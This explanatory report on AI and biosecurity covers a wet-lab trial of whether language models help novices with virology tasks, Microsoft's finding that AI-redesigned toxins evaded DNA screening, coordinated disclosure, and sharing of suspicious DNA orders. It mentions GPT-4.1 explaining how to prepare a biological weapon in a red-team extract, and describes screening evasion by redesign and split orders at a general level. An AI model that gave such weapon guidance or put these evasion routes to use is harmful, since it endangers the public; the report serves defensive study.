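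Hong and colleagues therefore combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model that also allowed for differences in people's skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30 in 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that about 43 could do it with language models, with an interval from 22 to 79. The best guess is a modest benefit, and the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%, but the results are also consistent with no benefit or a large one.

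This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the team devised the analysis after the trial. The researchers tried several statistical models and chose one by a standard test of predictive accuracy. The other models gave broadly similar combined estimates, which is reassuring about the choice of model but doesn't make up for the small number of participants.

The model seems to have helped people start the tasks and make progress, but not often to finish them. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it when the team counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions. The team also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate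 than the internet group on 21 of them.

These results do not measure the danger from a real attacker. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from beginning to end. An attacker might also have more than eight weeks or previous training, but most would lack the fully equipped laboratory that participants had. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst case, partly because the models dated from mid-2025 and newer ones have specialised training in biology.

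### Who paid and who could stop publication

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. Since AI developers fund the Forum, some of the money came indirectly from companies whose models the participants used. Turning off the safety classifiers presumably required the developers' cooperation too. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Forum's other three members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, for helping to design and run the study.

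The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The decision to publish went to a ten-member advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered the risks and gave its approval. The Forum and Sentinel Bio did have a representative each on this board, with Meserole representing the Forum.

There was a good reason for such a board. If the models had helped novices enormously, attackers might have learned from a detailed paper which tasks to give a chatbot. But the same finding would have embarrassed the developers, and if it had been withheld, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the reason was security or the developers' reputations.

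Registering the trial in advance offered some protection, because other researchers could have asked about it if no results appeared. The team also settled its statistical plan before learning who belonged to which group. After the laboratory work ended, it lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus to match what its own staff could achieve with the materials supplied, but it did so before the groups were revealed to the analysts. The funders' role on the board is a weakness, though nothing in the published account suggests that it changed the result.

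### What the transcripts added

One explanation for the poor completion rates is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and watching and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits this explanation. If this were the only cause of the low completion rates, better chatbots might not raise them much.

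The trial already contained evidence for a less comforting explanation. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice has little chance of noticing such errors. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

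*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on a closer reading of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, an American research institute. It found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. It also showed that advice from 2026 models was more accurate than advice from mid-2025 models. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

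This makes the trial's main result less reassuring than it looked in February. Developers can correct bad advice by training better models, and they appear to be doing so, whereas poor manual skill would have remained a barrier for longer. But Rodriguez and colleagues measured advice, and a novice with perfect advice can still contaminate a dish of cells. Only another laboratory trial with newer models could show how many more people would finish.

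The two groups of researchers were also connected. Hong and colleagues thank SecureBio and RAND staff, including one person who later worked on the transcripts, for help with the original study. This connection gave the second team a good understanding of the data, but it also meant that their check was not fully independent.

### Deciding who sees a biology result

A full report on a dangerous biology test could itself be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum addressed this in a brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, dated 18 March 2025, ten days before it announced its information-sharing agreement. Reporting tiers divide the contents of a test report according to who may read them, so a developer can publish some of the report and restrict the rest.

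The wet-lab trial shows which information might be made public and which might be restricted. The paper reports how many people finished, how the team chose them and how it did the statistics, all of which the public can safely see. The conversations are more sensitive because someone who separated the good advice from the bad would have a useful troubleshooting guide, so it makes sense to give complete transcripts only to vetted researchers.

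Rival developers and governments need something in between. If a company's test suggested that its new model helped novices far more than earlier ones had, other developers would want to know which skill had improved so they could check their own models for it. The Forum's agreement allows members to share this as a capability of concern. Officials would need enough detail to judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Neither group would necessarily need the hazardous answers.

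Some material is probably best kept inside the company or with whoever wrote the test. If questions and answers circulate widely, they can end up in training data, and a high score may then mean only that a model has seen the answers. Scores for unreleased models also reveal competitive secrets, but that is a much weaker reason to withhold them from a government than from a rival.

Bowman and colleagues published an extract in which GPT-4.1 explained how to prepare a biological weapon. They removed the five detailed steps and the name of the agent, but their sentence introducing the extract says that it was anthrax. This probably caused no harm, since the steps were the dangerous part. It shows that even careful editors can miss details, and that sorting has to cover the commentary as well as the data.

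The harder problem is deciding who assigns results to tiers. A developer that sorts its own results can withhold an embarrassing one from the public and cite safety, and readers of the public version cannot tell. An outside specialist who could see the whole report would make the system easier to trust.

### What a joint test adds

A company's own testers tend to look for the faults they already know about. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic had tested OpenAI's models for whistleblowing and other unusual behaviour that OpenAI's own tests covered less, but said the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. On that evidence, the exercise confirmed known concerns more than it revealed new ones. Confirmation from a competitor still has some value, because a competitor has much less reason than the model's developer to quietly drop an unflattering test.

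Both companies had some reason to soften their criticism, though. Each knew that the other would soon publish a report on its models, and they exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings. Each also chose which tests to run. Outsiders can read the published reports but can't tell whether either company left something out as a courtesy.

Pooling helps laboratory trials mainly by making them larger. Earlier public studies of hands-on work were rare, and they were either very short or had ten participants or fewer. With a completion rate near 6%, a trial with so few participants would often end without a success in either group. Even 153 novices working for eight weeks were too few for a precise answer, and three developers running separate trials would each have had to recruit at least that many.

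Participants could move between the three companies' models, so the trial can't show which model helped novices most. The paper also came out six months after the last laboratory session, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models before the sessions ended. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month still has to rely on faster tests of its own, and a joint trial is more useful for checking whether those tests predict anything.

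Companies can get some of the benefit of joint tests without coordinating. Anthropic has published several of its tests, including the one with the hidden harmful task, and Bowman and colleagues think open release will reach more developers than paired exercises can. Any developer can run a published test on an unreleased model without showing that model to a rival. This works less well for biology, where the most informative questions often should not be published.

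## Microsoft and the DNA suppliers: finding and fixing a screening gap

By October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer there, had found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognised it. They could not yet publish the results safely, so they told suppliers, worked with them and software makers on a fix, and published the full study two years later. Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but this work began well before the Forum's information-sharing agreement and included DNA suppliers, which the agreement leaves out.

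### Why redesigned proteins were hard to spot

Many toxins are proteins, which are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acids. The order of the amino acids largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. DNA carries the instructions for building the chain, so someone who wants a new protein usually starts by ordering DNA.

Most screening software compares each order with known sequences of concern and flags close matches. A plagiarism checker works similarly. It catches a copied paragraph, and probably a lightly edited one, but it can miss a thorough rewrite that keeps the meaning and shares few phrases with the original. Horvitz's team called its work the Paraphrase Project for this reason.

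Proteins can be paraphrased because quite different chains of amino acids sometimes fold into similar shapes. An average protein has about 300 amino acids, which allows 20³⁰⁰ possible chains. AI design tools can pick out chains that are likely to fold into a chosen shape, which is very useful for developing drugs. But James Diggans, a vice president at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, explained in an October 2025 Microsoft Research podcast that screening relies on a protein's resemblance to known threats to judge its risk, and that these tools make resemblance a less reliable guide.

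AI redesign changes the protein as well as the DNA. Suppliers had already dealt with a simpler version of this problem, in which only the DNA changed. Different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, and biologists often rewrite DNA to make it work better in a particular organism. Once that became common, suppliers could no longer rely on comparing DNA alone and had to compare the resulting proteins as well.

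### What the team tested

Horvitz was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity at the University of Washington. He asked Wittmann whether AI tools could rewrite the poison ricin, and Wittmann generated thousands of variants on a computer. Microsoft then approached the heads of Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), to find out whether their software would catch the variants. Nearly all of them passed the screening. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names only these two suppliers, but The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that four took part in this first test.

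The software makers found that they could adjust their tools to catch the ricin variants. But the same adjustment might not have worked on other toxins, so the team expanded the test to 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins that governments control or worry about and 10 came from viruses. News reports differ on the total number of variants. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives more than 70,000, and WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* gives more than 75,000.

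Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Science*, in the paper *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The 12 authors came from Microsoft, the two suppliers, three developers of screening software (RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid), the University of Birmingham and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva that works on safeguards for biology.

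The team ran the variants through four screening tools. Missing a variant that would have folded into a useless shape did not matter much, so the researchers predicted every variant's structure and scored both their confidence in the prediction and how closely the predicted shape matched the original protein. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work, and so the most important to catch.

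Before the repair, detection of these variants varied widely between tools, and in some cases the software flagged barely any of them. The "up to 100%" in eWeek's headline describes the worst case, not the average. After the repair, detection rose to 97%, according to IDT. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports the same result as a miss rate of about 3% for potentially dangerous sequences.

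That 3% is hard to convert into a level of danger. An attacker could try more than one design, so the chance of stopping a persistent attacker might be lower than 97%. But a customer whose orders kept setting off alarms would attract attention, and some of the designs that got through would probably not work.

### Would the proteins have worked?

Nobody made any of the variants. The researchers assessed them entirely by computer, so although the software missed designs that looked right in that assessment, the study did not show that any of them would poison someone.

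Making the redesigned toxins to test whether they still worked would have been dangerous. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) instead used harmless proteins as stand-ins and tested redesigned versions of them in a laboratory. It found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape and still lose its activity. The AI tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and got past screening. The testing also took a lot of time, skill and money, which an attacker would need too.

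This is the best evidence that the original gap was less dangerous than it first appeared, but it has limits. "Not reliably" leaves room for occasional successes, and a toxin may tolerate redesign better or worse than a harmless stand-in. In a later abstract, Ikonomova and colleagues restrict their conclusion to design models in common use in early 2024. Wittmann, Horvitz and Diggans worked on both studies, so the laboratory check was not fully independent.

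### How long the repair will last

In July 2026, the same team tested whether cutting a redesigned gene into short pieces would hide it from the repaired software (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Two of the four repaired tools performed well without further changes. A third missed too many pieces, and the fourth raised too many false alarms on harmless proteins, which would waste a supplier's time and might lead its staff to ignore warnings. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better.

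The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than it might sound. The researchers used only designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole, which excluded those hardest to detect. They also gave each tool all the pieces of a gene as a single order. If a customer split the pieces among several suppliers, a supplier might receive none that its tool would flag.

The designs came from the original project, so the follow-up did not test newer design tools. Those tools have continued to improve. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports. Diggans wants the Paraphrase exercise repeated about every six months. That seems sensible, since each repair addresses what design tools could do at the time of the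 test.

Wittmann and colleagues warn that current screening software would become ineffective if AI tools learned to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Software would then have to predict what a protein does. The 2026 paper *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because only a small fraction of possible proteins can work at all, and a model could learn what those proteins have in common. It proposes starting with toxins, which it considers the easiest case. However, Wittmann and colleagues found no such tool ready for everyday use and doubt that a short piece of DNA would always contain enough information for a prediction.

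AI developers could also make the designs their tools produce easier to recognise. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a prototype from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A supplier could then tell that an order came from a tool that adds watermarks. Watermarking would not have solved the problem Microsoft found, because people can choose an open-source tool that doesn't add one.

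### Two years from discovery to publication

The team repaired the software much faster than it published the study.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Twist and IDT test the ricin variants; Microsoft shows the results to a few trusted people, including some in government |
| One to two weeks after the discovery | Software makers repair the major screening tools |
| About July 2024 | The team tells the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and directs its members to the updated software |
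| December 2024 | The team posts a preprint without the most sensitive details |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study |

The first outsiders to learn of the problem were therefore companies that could act on it, followed by government officials. According to The Tech, Greg McKelvey, then a biosecurity official at the National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and advised the scientists not to distribute it. Horvitz recalled that a biosecurity official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computing, a zero day is a flaw that defenders do not know about, so they have no time to prepare before someone exploits it.

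Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a response team like those that handle serious software flaws. Its members had to decide whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included, and that everyone else could be told later.

That left most DNA suppliers uninformed for about nine months. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has more than 40 members in 10 countries, many of them competitors, and a secret known to all of them would have been more likely to leak. The first repair had also been tested only on ricin. Diggans, who chairs the consortium, said members were grateful to hear about the problem and its solution together. Still, suppliers that did not know about the gap had no reason to check their customers more carefully in the meantime.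 Some suppliers may have received the repair earlier in a routine software update without learning what it was for.

The delay after July 2024 is harder to justify as protection, because the suppliers had a fix by then. Wittmann said the team spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, hoped other researchers could follow the same process much faster.

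Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes the repair as distributed to DNA suppliers worldwide, but neither Horvitz nor Diggans said on the podcast how many firms had installed it. Suppliers that haven't made the consortium's voluntary commitment to screen are a particular concern. Someone also has to pay for later updates, check that they work, and check that suppliers use them.

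### How this differs from fixing software

Security researchers call this approach coordinated disclosure. For example, someone who finds a flaw in a web browser tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Microsoft followed the same order with the screening tools.

In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain that flaws in screening software tend to affect several tools at once. The causes include mistakes in public databases and changes in what biologists know. A new discovery can therefore make every tool outdated on the same day, even without a programming error. Whoever notices has to warn several competing companies together, whereas a browser flaw often affects one company's product.

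DNA suppliers can refuse to make a hazardous design, which gives them one advantage over software companies, because an attacker who finds a browser flaw needs no supplier.

Microsoft had to put together its own response team, but the next person who finds a flaw may not have to assemble one. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which grew out of the suppliers' consortium, maintains a common definition of sequences of concern. Alexanian and colleagues report that it has written data-sharing agreements based on standard cybersecurity practice and is setting up a permanent group to coordinate testers and software makers. Its members have already had to respond together to at least one other study.

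Companies may also be more willing to take part if they know a bad result will not embarrass them. In the 2026 follow-up, Wittmann and colleagues refer to the software makers only as Providers 1 to 4. This protects the firm whose tool missed too many pieces, but makes the results less useful to a supplier deciding which tool to buy. Wittmann and colleagues warn in the same paper that the differences between tools are a risk for such suppliers.

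### Who may see the withheld data

Experts gave the team conflicting advice about publishing. Some thought nobody should ever share this kind of information because misuse could be so harmful. Others argued that people needed it to build defences. The December 2024 preprint left out a good deal, and the reviewers at *Science* later asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld.

The solution was managed access, which means giving hazardous data or tools only to vetted users, with more vetting for more dangerous material. The team put much of the missing information back into the published paper. For the rest, it considered how much each item would help someone who wanted to do harm, compared with what that person could already do using public tools. It then sorted the restricted material into three tiers:

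1. the redesigned protein sequences
2. the sequences together with a record of whether the screening tools caught them
3. the computer code for the whole process

IBBIS runs the scheme, and a committee reviews each request. Applicants need a reason for wanting the material and a link to a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one. Alexanian said the organisers wanted most people to qualify and had concentrated on what should rule someone out. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it has made a mistake. The arrangement has no end date, and IBBIS also handles requests for the data from the 2026 follow-up.

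The organisers based the vetting on the checks that DNA suppliers make on their customers. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes growing agreement that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and look more closely at anyone ordering a sequence of concern, but also persistent uncertainty about how much checking is enough and how to reach a decision. IBBIS presumably faces the same uncertainty when, for example, a graduate student at a little-known university asks for the code.

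Other organisations are using or developing similar controls. Scientists who want to use restricted sequences or keywords on Biohub's platform can apply through its *Request for Research Access* form, and approval can take up to 30 days. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes applying such controls to AI models as well as data. The Initiative plans to build a platform to demonstrate how this could work.

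### Can other scientists check the results?

Scientists normally expect to be able to repeat published work. Without the variants and the record of which ones the tools caught, they cannot confirm the 97% figure or check how the team calculated it. Secrecy also makes a warning less persuasive. Alexanian said that scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the study more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity, because those papers often contained little data.

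Managed access restricts replication but does not prevent it. Approved scientists can get the sequences, the screening results and the code, which is more than many ordinary papers provide. People without approval can still read the general method and try a similar test on harmless proteins.

Withholding the code will not stop an expert, since the team built its process from open-source tools and believed that an expert could repeat the experiment within hours. It mainly slows down people with less skill, and there are probably many more of them. The restriction seems worth the inconvenience to honest researchers, provided that IBBIS answers requests quickly and rarely turns them down.

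The arrangement is weaker on independence. Alexanian helped write both the original study and the follow-up, and her organisation, IBBIS, controls access to the data behind them. A scientist who suspects that the repaired tools perform worse than reported has to apply to IBBIS for the data, and any appeal against a refusal also goes to IBBIS. Nothing suggests that it has treated a critic unfairly, and written reasons for each refusal would make unfairness easier to spot. But neither Horvitz nor Alexanian said on the podcast who sits on the committee, and its refusals would be easier to trust if at least one member had no connection to the project.

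## DNA suppliers and the sharing of suspicious orders

Better software helps a DNA supplier judge the orders it receives but does not show what the same customer bought, or tried to buy, from a competitor. To find that out, suppliers would have to share information about orders and customers. The White House called for this in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but the main reporting duty in the screening policy it issued in November 2026 is to federal authorities.

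### The suppliers' own agreement

American DNA suppliers began checking orders before the government gave them any guidance. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private developers wrote screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. In 2006, a Guardian reporter managed to order parts of the smallpox genome by mail, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The reporter was still a long way from having a virus, but the order showed how little some suppliers checked.

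A group of suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. In October 2010, HHS published the American government's first guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. The guidance was voluntary, and the industry turned it into a common standard, which was updated in 2017.

Jason Gammack, whose company makes DNA to order, describes the members' protocol in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. When an order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use, then decides whether to make the DNA.

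The 80% figure from 2017 is the members' share of capacity, but an attacker needs only one small company that doesn't screen orders. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) instead set a goal for the share of companies. They want more than 80% of those selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that the share is lower now.

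Through the Consortium, competitors can learn about weaknesses in screening, as they did in July 2024 when Microsoft's team told them about the redesigned toxins. But in the process Gammack describes, a supplier investigates a suspicious order and decides alone. Members may well telephone one another about a troubling customer, though the White House's call for data sharing in 2025 suggests that they had no dependable system for sharing such warnings.

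Suppliers have had clearer instructions about what to tell the authorities. The 2024 federal framework called on them to report potentially illegitimate orders involving sequences of concern and to keep purchase records, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) explains.

*Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, made a reasonable case for leaving all this to the industry under voluntary guidelines, because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology does. But Gammack, whose company follows the Consortium's rules, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale.

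### Why nobody sees a split order

When a customer splits an order among several suppliers, each one sees a small purchase that may not resemble anything dangerous, from a customer who may look ordinary. Nobody has the suppliers' combined records, which contain the only evidence that something is wrong.

Gammack expects AI to make this worse by helping people divide a design into components that look harmless on their own. Researchers are making progress on the easier version of the problem, in which all the pieces go to one supplier. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, a Vietnamese news report, describes GED, an algorithm from Ben-Gurion University in Israel. GED estimates how hard it would be to join the pieces of an order into a known toxin sequence. On the researchers' test data, it detected every disguised sequence without a false alarm.

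That is a very good result, though real orders are likely to be messier than a test set. GED also needs all the pieces in one place, so it cannot detect a split order.

Suppliers could fill the gap by sharing two kinds of record, each of which would help catch different people. A record of refused customers would help against a buyer who tries one supplier after another. If one supplier refuses a buyer because his laboratory does not exist, the next would know to ask about the laboratory. But this record would probably miss a well-planned order split among several suppliers, because none of them would have refused any part of it.

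A record of everyone's orders could reveal an order split among several suppliers if they could match sequences as well as names, since an attacker could use a different name with each company. Such a record would also be far more sensitive. A drug company's orders can show which protein it is working on long before it announces a product, and a supplier's competitors would like to have its customer list for their sales staff. Some systems can compare such lists without revealing them. Even then, someone would have to distinguish attackers from the many honest laboratories that buy from several suppliers because of price or delivery time.

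### What a second warning is worth

The number of false alarms limits how useful any shared record can be. In an invented example, 100,000 customers each buy from two suppliers, A and B, during a year, and ten of them are malicious. Each supplier's checks flag 90% of malicious customers and 1% of honest ones.

Supplier A flags nine of the ten malicious customers. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 honest ones, or about 1,000 people. Someone on A's list therefore has about a 0.9% chance (9 in 1,009) of being malicious. The checks are fairly accurate, but most people on the list are honest because honest customers are so much more common.

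Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add more evidence:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (chance of a flag if malicious ÷ chance of a flag if honest)

Before any flag, the odds that a customer is malicious are 10 to 99,990, or roughly 1 to 10,000. The fraction in brackets is 90% divided by 1%, which is 90, so A's flag raises the odds to about 1 to 111. If B independently flags the same customer, the odds are multiplied by 90 again and become about 90 to 111, which is a probability of about 45%.

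| Who goes on the shared list | Malicious customers listed | Honest customers listed | Chance that a listed customer is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone A flags | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Anyone either supplier flags | 10 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
| Only people both suppliers flag | 8 | 10 | 45% |

Requiring two flags turns a nearly useless list into one that an investigator could work through in a week or two. But the new list misses two of the ten malicious customers, and more than half of the people on it are still honest.

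The 45% figure holds only if the two flags are independent, and often they would not be. Suppliers that use the same software or the same list of dangerous sequences make the same mistakes, and both would flag an honest scientist who studies a controlled toxin for the same reason. If B flagged half of the honest customers whom A had flagged, instead of 1%, about 500 honest people would have two flags, and the chance that someone with two flags was malicious would fall to 1.6%. The second flag is much more informative if it is based on different evidence, such as a delivery address that belongs to an empty flat.

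The result also depends on how many customers are malicious, which nobody knows. If one in 100,000 were malicious instead of ten, a customer with two independent flags would have only about a 7.5% chance of being malicious.

Suppliers can improve these numbers by having staff review each flag before sharing it. If A's staff cleared 95% of the honest customers on its list and none of the malicious ones, A would refuse about 50 honest customers and nine malicious ones. A customer refused by A would then have a 15% chance of being malicious, even without information from B. A record of refusals would therefore be much more useful than a record of automatic alarms.

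Reviewing flagged orders is expensive, though. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that suppliers can automate most screening, but a highly paid employee has to review anything close to a match. The price of genes keeps falling while the cost of screening hardly changes. A supplier that struggles to review its own flagged orders will not be eager to write them up for competitors.

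### Blacklists and appeals

The effect on the ten honest customers with two flags would depend on how suppliers used the list. If an entry only prompted a call to the customer's university, most would lose a day or two. If every supplier refused to sell to anyone on the list, a graduate student could lose a project because two companies misunderstood an order. Without sharing, a customer whom one supplier wrongly refuses can go to another, but a shared blacklist would remove that option for honest people as well as attackers.

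The mistakes would probably affect some customers more than others. Vaccine researchers order sequences of concern for good reasons, and scientists at new companies or little-known colleges have fewer ways to prove who they are. Monrad and colleagues include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their goals for 2030, and a list that scared such people away would work against that goal.

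A fair system would let people appeal, but appeals can also help attackers. Another of Sentinel Bio's goals is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that attackers should not easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. A detailed explanation of a refusal would weaken this ambiguity, because a buyer who learns that his address or sequence caused the refusal can change it.

One compromise would be to tell customers that an entry exists and which documents would clear it, without saying which check they failed. Someone other than the supplier that made the entry should hear the appeal, since that supplier has a reason to defend its decision. Corrections would have to reach every company that received the original warning. Old entries could expire unless a supplier renewed them with new evidence.

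It would also help if suppliers recorded facts, such as "the laboratory did not answer three emails", instead of conclusions, such as "suspected bioterrorist". The next company could then make its own judgement rather than rely on the first supplier's. Deciding separately could also reduce the antitrust risk that arises when competitors agree not to serve someone.

### From the Action Plan to a duty to report

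The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that DNA suppliers share data to identify potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Federal rules on DNA screening were unsettled at the time. The 2024 framework had made federal life sciences funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screened, but in May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues still found the path forward uncertain.

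The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from suppliers on an official list. The policy takes effect in phases and will be in full force in October 2027.

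To get on the list, a supplier must verify its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software or a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers must also keep screening records and customer correspondence for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Those records could help investigators reconstruct a split order after an attack or a tip, even if nobody noticed the split when the orders came in.

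Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. NIST will now set standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both screeners and suppliers by trying to evade their screening. This should improve screening at the weakest suppliers. It will also make suppliers' flags less independent, because a mistake in NIST's list could mislead all of them at once.

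Buyers face penalties as well. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. A single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy.

### Whether suppliers may warn one another

NTI and CITI Program describe duties to report to government. Verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, suppliers report concerns they could not resolve, and NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures.

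It is unclear whether NSTM-6 also permits suppliers to tell one another about a customer. A duty to report to the FBI neither requires nor forbids warning competitors. A cautious supplier would probably want explicit permission before naming a customer to a rival, since the customer might sue over a mistake. The Action Plan's proposal would have met that need if it had led to an agreed system with rules about who could share what.

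Reporting to the FBI can replace some of the sharing between suppliers. If suppliers A and B both report the same person, the FBI can connect the two reports without either supplier learning about that person's business with the other, and nobody has to run a blacklist.

Reporting to the FBI works less well when speed matters. Supplier B has to decide this week whether to ship an order, and it will not know that A refused unless an official tells it. The FBI may also receive many reports about honest people. In the invented example, A's checks produced about 1,009 flags, of which nine were correct. If A passed on all of them, agents would have to do sorting that A's staff could do more easily with a phone call, but agents could manage the 59 cases that remained after the staff's review.

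Orders split among several suppliers are even harder to catch, because a piece that sets off no alarm produces no report. A screening service that works for several suppliers is probably the most likely to notice a split order, since it handles several of the pieces. Its contracts and the rules NIST writes would determine whether it may compare one client's orders with another's.

### What critics say the policy misses

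*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, gives the reactions of three American scientists, all of whom saw some value in the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected it to make misuse harder.

Esvelt's main technical objection is that the policy requires screening only from 50 nucleotides upwards. He thinks an attacker could buy many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. The limit is still stricter than the one in the 2024 framework, which had suppliers examine stretches of 200 nucleotides, with a change due in October 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security). Joining many pieces also takes skill, so the gap is probably more useful to a trained biologist than to a novice.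 But sharing flags would not close it, because suppliers would have none to share for orders they did not have to check.

Gronvall pointed to the benchtop synthesisers that laboratories already own. New ones may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This rule does not apply to older machines, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. Someone with an older machine may not need to order DNA from a supplier. Gronvall also noted that people can make dangerous pathogens by modifying existing DNA instead of synthesising it from scratch.

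Funding is another weakness. NIST has about a year to write standards, verify screeners and run tests, but NTI reports that the agency's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy was not sure the money would arrive. If it doesn't, the official list could become another honour system, because nobody would have tested the companies on it.

The largest gap is that NSTM-6 does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals that take no federal research money. The policy encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no enforcement of this. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. One that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker could look for such a supplier.

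Gronvall also complains that the policy applies only in the United States. Its reach may be wider than that, because foreign suppliers that want to sell to American universities have a reason to meet the standard. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that such market pressure could spread screening without a treaty. But this pressure would have little effect on foreign suppliers with no such customers.

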